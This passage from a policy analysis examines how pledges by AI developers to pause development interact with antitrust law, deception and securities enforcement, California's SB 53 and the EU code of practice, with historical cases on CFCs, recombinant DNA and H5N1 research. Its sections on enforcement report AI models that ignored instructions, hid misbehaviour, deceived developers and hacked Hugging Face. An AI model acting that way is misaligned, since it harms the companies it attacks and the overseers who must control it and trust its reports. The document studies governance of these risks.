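European law could be stricter about such statements. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that European officials, discussing pricing software, consider concerted practices or an exchange of information enough to bring a case. Alaga and Schuett think that any communication between developers about plans to pause could break the same law. However, the European Commission can exempt whole categories of agreement, as it has for some joint research.

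### What the companies asked and what officials answered

In September 2026 OpenAI asked members of Congress whether companies could legally coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to a Wired report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. Amodei wrote in a footnote to his essay that month that some coordination might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", as quoted by Holland & Knight.

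The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman believed OpenAI did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared the collaboration to airlines helping each other with safety.

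Lehane's answer doesn't settle OpenAI's question to Congress. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the three companies' talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a wider agreement to slow or halt development. Companies can tell each other how a model escaped from a test without agreeing on how fast to build the next one. Altman is right that existing law lets a company pause by itself, admit evaluators and share much of its safety research. The main step that might have to wait is a joint halt.

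*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and accused the companies of "moat digging", meaning that they wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He had said on 17 September that any frontier developer that wanted a meeting would get one, but that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

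Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it, which is reassuring for companies that want to exchange warnings. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these officials' statements, notes that discussions about release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation come much closer to what the law forbids.

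Some of the opposition came from other AI developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has a commercial reason to object, but an exemption could let them agree on standards that suit themselves.

### Ways to make a joint pause lawful

The agencies could explain in advance which agreements they would not challenge. They published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update. Felstead wants the new version to describe when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Woodward said the administration was also considering updating a 2014 statement that allows companies to share technical information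 about cyberattacks. A statement like that would not by itself tell developers whether they could agree on the pace of their work.

A group of companies can also send the Justice Department a specific plan and ask for a business review letter. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. Even a favorable reply states only the department's present intention and does not stop a state or a customer from suing. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried.

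In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about a coordinated AI slowdown. Most opposed a special exemption but thought guidance would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One doubted that antitrust agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, since this might lead them to excuse restraints on competition for many other social aims.

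Congress could give stronger protection than the agencies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 ensures that courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss, so in the earlier example they would owe $500 million instead of $1.5 billion. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

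A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. Bloomberg reported in September that legislators had added it to the annual defence bill. The exemption would make it legally safer for a developer to tell its rivals about the danger that had led it to pause, but would not clearly permit them to agree to pause together.

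Companies could also work through standards bodies, because the 1993 act gives those bodies similar protection while they develop standards. A standards body could specify the tests a model should pass and the safeguards it should have, and let each company set its own timetable. This might slow development if the tests were demanding. One member of the Chamber's panel thought this approach could work without any change in the law, but another recalled that industries had long used safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition.

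A government order would remove most of the antitrust risk. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop when its model crossed a specified threshold, the companies would not need to agree among themselves. Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and can give participants a defence against antitrust claims. Nobody has established that the Act would cover an AI pause, and using it would require the support of a president who rejected a slowdown in September. A binding law would apply whether or not companies were willing to join. If the government enforced it, each company could count on the others to stop, which is the assurance it seeks from a reciprocal pledge.

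## Enforcement against companies that do not comply

No American statute yet requires an AI company to stop training when a model proves dangerous. Officials who want to act against a company that keeps training have to use other laws, and which ones they can use depends on whether the company promised to stop. Alder, one of the invented companies introduced earlier, promised to stop training larger models if tests showed that one could help a novice make a biological weapon. If Alder finds such a model and keeps training larger ones, officials can accuse it of misleading people. That charge isn't available against a company that made no promise, so officials need a law that covers its conduct directly.

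### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material, that is, likely to affect their decisions. The FTC would have its strongest case against Alder if the company kept telling customers that it followed its safety policy after secretly ignoring a test result. The case would be much weaker if Alder had openly dropped the policy first, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause. Alder could also argue that its pledge was not material, because someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has probably never heard of it, although a hospital may care how carefully a developer tests its models.

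The FTC usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives customers. It first obtains an order, then can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. A seven-year process is too slow for a dispute about an AI model that the company will replace within months.

State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, accusing them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The case mostly concerns harm to users, including children, rather than how OpenAI develops its models.

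California's lawsuit of 16 November concerns pledges much more directly. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. He alleges that the company was developing models that ignored instructions, hid their misbehaviour and attacked other companies' computers. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

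The state also wants $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, for example, the maximum would be $250 million.

Bonta's suit shows that an official will use a company's statements about safety against it, though he is not accusing OpenAI of breaking a promise to pause. The suit could also lead to a limited compulsory halt if the judge forbade certain tests until OpenAI had better safeguards.

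Officials have more power over a company that made its promise to them. When OpenAI needed clearance from California attorney general Rob Bonta to restructure in 2025, it signed a binding agreement that included a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). An official could likewise ask a developer for a pledge to pause when it next needs permission for something.

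### Promises to investors

Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave investors a new way to enforce its promises. A listed company that misleads investors about something important may have to compensate them for their losses. Investors who bought shares in ordinary trading have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Those who sue over the documents for a share sale generally need to prove only that the documents were materially wrong.

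Suppose Alder is publicly traded and says it has stopped training a dangerous model, but secretly continues. When this becomes public, its shares fall from $100 to $90. Investors who bought 50 million shares in the meantime and still hold them could claim up to $500 million. The government can also sue. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

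Securities law protects people who lose money on shares rather than the public at risk from AI. If investors expected Alder to earn more by breaking its pledge, its share price might rise on the news, and they would have no loss to claim. Alder could also legally cancel its pledge by telling investors. Courts often dismiss claims based on vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously" because no sensible investor relies on them, so a precise promise to stop creates much more legal risk than a general one.

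### Laws that hold companies to their own plans

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to making pledges to pause enforceable. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings estimated that there are roughly five to eight of these larger companies. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

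An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that SB 53 does not set particular standards for these plans. But under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to follow its own plan can owe up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can sue. A developer therefore doesn't have to promise a pause, but if its plan includes one, ignoring it is illegal.

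The first public accusation came within weeks, when the Midas Project complained about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's plan required models with this classification to have safeguards against deceiving their developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model couldn't. It conceded that the plan's wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

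OpenAI had labeled the model high-risk without definitive evidence that it was. This caution exposed the company to the accusation, because it would not yet have owed the safeguards if it had waited for proof. If officials punish companies for mistakes that follow an early warning, companies will have a reason to give fewer warnings.

The hacking of Hugging Face in July raised the question of whether OpenAI had to carry out a promised halt. In its plan, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of a model at the "critical" risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Later that month, several experts told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that the models seemed to have reached that level. The head of the Midas Project agreed but saw room for dispute, because the definition refers to software flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been serious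 enough. OpenAI made its own finding about its Astra model around two weeks later. To punish such a delay, a court would have to decide when the company should have known, using the company's own definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a plan.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The hack involved about 700 AI agents, but a state emergency official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, outside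 a test meant to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hack arguably met parts of that definition, but perhaps not all of it.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But it defines an incident the same way SB 53 does, so New York would not necessarily have heard about the hack either. CSIS also notes that RAISE, unlike most such laws, does not protect whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell officials that a company has ignored its own threshold.

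### The incentive to promise less

If a company can be penalized for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one, it has a reason to promise less. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its plan as long as it publishes the change. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said the law requires little more than a voluntary plan of the company's choice and honesty about it. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, warned this year that many developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

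A developer can also keep its strongest promises out of the legal document. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that the company will submit one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. Anthropic may have wanted the legal document to cover only what the law requires. In either case, if a promise appears only in the scaling policy, California would probably have to treat a breach as deception rather than rely on the simpler rule that a company must follow its plan.

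The fines alone are too small to explain much of this retreat. The maximum fine, $1 million, is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered by the main duties. Developers probably worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity. They had also been weakening their promises before SB 53 took effect. A law could remove much of the incentive to weaken promises by specifying what every plan has to contain, including the point at which the developer will stop. A company could then not avoid liability by leaving that point out.

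### How pledges help officials reach a holdout

When some companies have made a pledge, officials who want to regulate the others can copy it. Lawfare, for example, describes SB 53 as formalising what a few developers such as Anthropic already did and extending it to companies that had not followed the best practices, including xAI. Similarly, Congress took a voluntary code for American companies in apartheid South Africa and later wrote it into law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, though none of the three requires a company that has not joined a pause to do so.

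A pledge may also help someone who sues a holdout for negligence. A person harmed by an AI system would have to show that its developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts look at what others in the industry do. In the best-known American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a 1928 storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but at least one did, and an appeals court held in 1932 that industry custom did not excuse the lack of radios. By the same reasoning, the fact that one or two AI companies took a precaution could help show that the rest should have taken it.

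The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later suggested that a company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a pause costs a developer $300 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected benefit is 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million, so the developer should pause. If the pause cuts the chance only to 0.9%, the expected benefit is $100 million and carrying on is reasonable.

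Rivals' behaviour can help a court estimate these numbers, and the halts of 2026 would be better evidence than an untested pledge. But a negligence case normally starts only after someone has suffered harm, and a company that caused a $100 billion disaster might be unable to pay for it.

Companies that have accepted limits can also support officials who want to impose them on others. Anthropic supported SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, and in June 2026 it compared frontier models to aircraft that regulators should be able to ground. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. These companies can supply technical knowledge that officials lack, but they may also hope to raise their rivals' costs.

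In September, a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI developers, citing the hacking incidents and industry insiders' warnings about the pace of development, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Their request for a new law suggests that they did not think the laws they already enforce were enough.

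### Why fewer violators are easier to deter

*The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), a paper by the crime policy researchers Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, presents a model that suggests another way pledges could help. A regulator with limited staff can punish only a few violators, so each is less likely to be punished when there are many. If some start to comply, the regulator can concentrate on the rest.

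Suppose a rule applies to five AI companies. Each gains 4 by violating it, the fine is 10, and the regulator can pursue only one violator, which it picks at random.

| Companies violating | Chance that each is fined | Expected fine | Does violating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 25% | 2.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 33% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 2 | 50% | 5 | No |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | No |

If all five companies violate the rule, none has a reason to stop alone. But if three comply because of a pledge, the other two each face an expected fine of 5, which is more than they gain by violating it. Once those two stop, no company has a reason to start again, because a lone violator would certainly pay 10. The regulator has then gotten all five to comply without fining anyone or adding staff.

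The three companies have to keep their pledge until the others comply. While two companies are still violating the rule, any one of the three would gain by joining them, because its expected fine would be only 3.3. The other violators would be safer too. A pledge with no penalty for breaking it might therefore collapse just before it worked.

Kleiman and Kilmer also show that a regulator can get all five companies to comply without volunteers. It can announce the order in which it will pursue violators, starting with company A. A complies because it would certainly be fined otherwise. B then becomes the regulator's first target and complies for the same reason, as do the rest in turn. But A will complain of being singled out, as OpenAI did in November.

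The model assumes that the regulator can prove every violation and that the fine is larger than the gain. If the regulator can prove a violation only 60% of the time, two violators each face an expected fine of 3, and violating is worthwhile again. Four companies would then have to comply before the last one was deterred. If the gain were 40, a fine of 10 would never deter a violation. SB 53's fines have the same problem. A developer that has spent $400 million on a training run is unlikely to abandon it to avoid a $1 million penalty.

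Officials have also so far concentrated on the company with the worst incident. California's first lawsuit over an escaped AI system was against OpenAI, which attracted attention because its models had hacked another company. OpenAI had also published a detailed safety plan with a promise to halt, which gave officials more to use against it. Bonta had opened an investigation of xAI in January, but over sexual images made with its chatbot, not over any refusal to join a safety commitment. One case can't settle how officials choose which companies to pursue.

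### Europe's code of practice

The European Union is a better test case because some companies signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI and others did not. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce those models' risks, and signing the code is one way to show compliance. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office safety plans that meet specified criteria, so it is harder for them to protect themselves by promising little than it is for companies under SB 53.

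The code contains a kind of pledge to pause if a model is too dangerous. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable, though each company judges this for itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and that it might take their commitments into account when setting fines. Companies that had not signed would have to explain how they complied with the Act, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's. They could also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The code has therefore become a standard even for companies that rejected it, and the Commission planned to scrutinize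 those companies more closely, much as Kleiman and Kilmer would advise.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, though this would not stop the company from training another one elsewhere. By early December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so its guidelines are still better evidence than its record of cases of how it treats holdouts.

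Even if the Commission follows its guidelines closely, Europe's experience supports only part of the claim that pledges make enforcement more likely. Meta has to obey the AI Act whether or not it signs the code, and the Commission can't fine it merely for refusing to sign. The binding law came first, and the voluntary code made it easier to apply. In the United States, companies would be pledging without such a law, and the White House Accord contains no penalties. Europe's experience also shows that it is risky to concentrate on companies that refuse to sign. The developer whose models broke into Hugging Face had signed the code, so a regulator watching only Meta would have missed that developer.

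### Hidden violations and valuable companies

Officials can't punish violations they don't know about. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their plans. California has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Hugging Face detected the July break-in, but the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible only because OpenAI disclosed it. Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because the company hasn't answered its detailed questions.

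Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most also attract the most scrutiny. OpenAI disclosed its incident and four months later was defending a lawsuit about it. A rival with a similar incident might not disclose it. Lower penalties for companies that report promptly would help, as would mandatory reporting that includes near misses.

Detecting a company that secretly kept training during a pause would be harder still. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. Inspectors therefore have a much better chance of finding a forbidden training run than forbidden use of a finished model. But training runs are becoming easier to hide, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.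 A run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slower rate, or about 28 at the faster rate, which a company could hide almost anywhere.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes registering chips, licensing their use and auditing data centres. It compares this to income tax, where the government sets the rates, employers withhold the money and auditors look for fraud. Each part depends on the others. For example, an auditor can't call a training run illegal until someone has set a limit. A pledge could suggest the limit, but only a government could track the chips of a company that refused to cooperate.

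Officials may also decide that a holdout is too valuable to punish. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI, so a state's large financial interest in a company does not always prevent enforcement.

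The federal government has a different reason to hesitate. Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing the lead over China. If three of five American developers paused, the other two would be easier to deter in Kleiman and Kilmer's model. But they would also be the only American companies still trying to stay ahead of China, so a president who cared most about that lead would have more reason to protect them than before the pause.

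## Earlier conditional halts by companies and scientists

The oldest AI pledges date from 2023, so there has been little time to see what laws they lead to. Some halts in other fields are much older. A chemical company promised in the 1970s to stop making a product if evidence showed it was harmful. Biologists suspended some of their own experiments in 1974 and again in 2012, and three technology companies stopped offering facial recognition to the police in 2020.

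### DuPont's promise about CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam packaging. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

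DuPont responded with newspaper advertisements, quoted in Smith (1998), in which its chairman wrote that if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard from ozone loss, "we are prepared to stop production of these compounds". The company told Congress more firmly that it "will stop". It did not define reputable evidence, and it would judge the evidence itself. *Du Pont*, a case study by campaigners, dates one of the advertisements to 30 June 1975 and reports that about two weeks later a trade magazine quoted the chairman as calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale".

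Meanwhile DuPont and other chemical companies paid for research and asked officials to wait two or three years for the results. The promise may have made waiting seem safer, but it did not prevent a ban on the largest use of CFCs. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in aerosols, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. Other consumer companies followed Johnson Wax, and federal agencies ordered a national phase-out in March 1978. CFC emissions from aerosols had already fallen 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

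Johnson Wax bought CFCs but did not make them, and other aerosol companies could easily copy its halt by switching to other gases or to mechanical pumps. DuPont, as a CFC manufacturer, could not stop as easily. European governments rejected the American approach, so European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. DuPont then argued that any further controls should be international.

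In the late 1970s DuPont spent $3 million to $4 million a year on substitutes. In the early 1980s new scientific reports cut the predicted ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont's spending on substitutes fell to zero. The company had not withdrawn its promise to stop, but it was no longer working to make stopping practical.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. DuPont concluded that the danger came from growth and did not treat the finding as triggering its pledge. In September 1986 it publicly supported an international limit on CFCs. A year later the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to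 cut certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993).

### The senators' letter

On 22 February 1988, Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger wrote to DuPont, challenging it to keep its promise. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reports that DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March. He repeated the promise but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 24 March he wrote to the senators again to say that DuPont would phase out CFCs completely.

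Between the two replies, an international scientific panel assembled by NASA had reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere, which the models had predicted only for the distant future. The panel's only member from industry was a DuPont scientist. He and a colleague recommended ending nearly all production, and senior managers agreed within a week.

The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that people generally saw the senators' letter as an embarrassment for the company. DuPont denied that the letter had affected its decision. When its officials visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter. The snub suggests that the letter bothered the company, but the panel's findings explain the timing better, because DuPont had refused to stop when it had only the letter and agreed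 once it also had the findings. The pledge probably made those findings harder to ignore, since Heckert had just repeated in writing that the company would stop if the science justified it.

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had really made its decision in 1986, largely for money. CFCs brought in about 2% of the company's sales at thin margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them, but nobody would pay that price while CFCs were legal. A law restricting CFCs would create a market for the substitutes, and few refrigerator buyers would notice the difference in price. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add only 3% to its cost. The EPA projected that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion in profits from the protocol and the shortages it caused, according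 to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

The commercial motive explains DuPont's support for a treaty better than its sudden promise of a full phase-out. In March 1988 the main substitutes were at least five years away and still had to pass safety tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reports that the company had recently seen a promising solvent prove highly toxic to laboratory animals. But DuPont also had reason to hurry. Its vice-president for external affairs warned colleagues that if they did not act, other producers would announce their withdrawal first and get the credit.

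Two other American producers, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, soon announced that they would leave the business but gave no dates. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reports that 15 users of CFCs in foam food packaging promised, weeks after DuPont's announcement, to switch by the end of the year. In Britain, a minister told Parliament that the chemical company ICI was rapidly increasing its investment in alternatives (Hansard, 1988). However, an ICI official said it had been clear for some time that these CFCs would disappear, so rivals may have been responding to the same science and treaty as DuPont.

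In 1990 the countries in the protocol agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the industry's position critical to the 1990 agreement, partly because DuPont's phase-out showed that a transition was feasible. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, 20 years after its promise and seven years after it had accepted the evidence, though Supermarket News reports that the EPA had asked it to extend production. The pledge included no deadline, so DuPont could accept that the condition was met and still take years to stop.

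### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics.

In July 1974 eleven prominent scientists, including some who had developed recombinant DNA techniques, published a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked colleagues around the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. The halt would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain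 them. The scientists conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated", and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of such work, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end the halt. Most of those judging whether the work was safe enough therefore wanted to do it. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules that matched the precautions to each experiment's supposed danger.

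The NIH turned these rules into guidelines in June 1976. The strictest level of containment required airlocks and showers, and some experiments had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, was in a hurry to publish. He recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". The voluntary restraint had lasted long enough for the NIH to write rules, but it might not have lasted much longer.

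The guidelines at first bound only researchers funded by the NIH, and soon also those funded by other federal agencies. They did not bind companies, but Judith Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most industries chose to comply. But The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* pointed out in 1978 that a researcher could avoid the rules by taking private funding.

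The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) reported a near-consensus that some form of federal legislation would come. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978, ranging from licences for laboratories to a complete moratorium until someone had assessed the risks. Two cleared committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A weaker bill in 1980 would only have required companies and other laboratories not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it either.

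Fredrickson, a participant who disliked the bills himself, attributes the change largely to lobbying by scientists, who disliked the bills' penalties. The danger had also begun to look smaller, as experts on infection thought the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, used in about 80% of studies, probably could not cause an epidemic. In 1981 the NIH exempted research with that strain from the guidelines. Some local governments did legislate. Time's *Doomsday* describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance slightly stricter than the NIH's rules after a moratorium on some of the research at Harvard and MIT.

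The scientists' letter clearly contributed to the guidelines, because within three months the NIH set up the committee the scientists had asked for, and that committee drafted the guidelines. The halt may also have first increased the demand for a law and later reduced it. It drew attention to a danger that few outsiders had heard of, and Fredrickson thought it led to "dangerous overreaction". The guidelines then gave legislators a reason to leave the matter to the NIH.

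### Transmissible bird flu

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread easily between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In December, the US government asked two journals to remove key details from the teams' papers in case someone used them to make a weapon.

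On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day pause on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier admitted they were worried a government might stop the research. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm, so the pause disrupted their work less than it would have a few months earlier.

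The pause's original 60-day term was not tied to any finding about safety. A month in, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing the pause until the authorities had clarified the conditions for safe work. The researchers agreed, so the end of the pause now depended on governments rather than a fixed date. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it would be unreasonable to wait until every country had decided. The pause ended on 23 January 2013, after 369 days.

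The United States and Japan still had no final rules. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that Fouchier planned to restart the part of his work that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for American guidelines. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called ending the pause "premature and irresponsible", because no independent body had weighed the benefits against the risks. *Nature* also regretted the lack of an independent assessment, though it credited the pause with prompting better explanations of safety precautions.

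During the pause, American officials issued a policy on research with dangerous potential uses, and a month after the pause ended they issued rules for funding H5N1 experiments. They were responding to the ferret studies and would probably have written such rules without a pause, but the pause gave them time to do so before more experiments took place.

In October 2014, the government itself stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. According to HHS, the health department, researchers already working under government contracts had to stop, while those with grants were asked to pause voluntarily. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites a series of safety incidents at government laboratories as the reason. These incidents were a more immediate cause than the scientists' pause, which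 had shown that the field could survive a halt.

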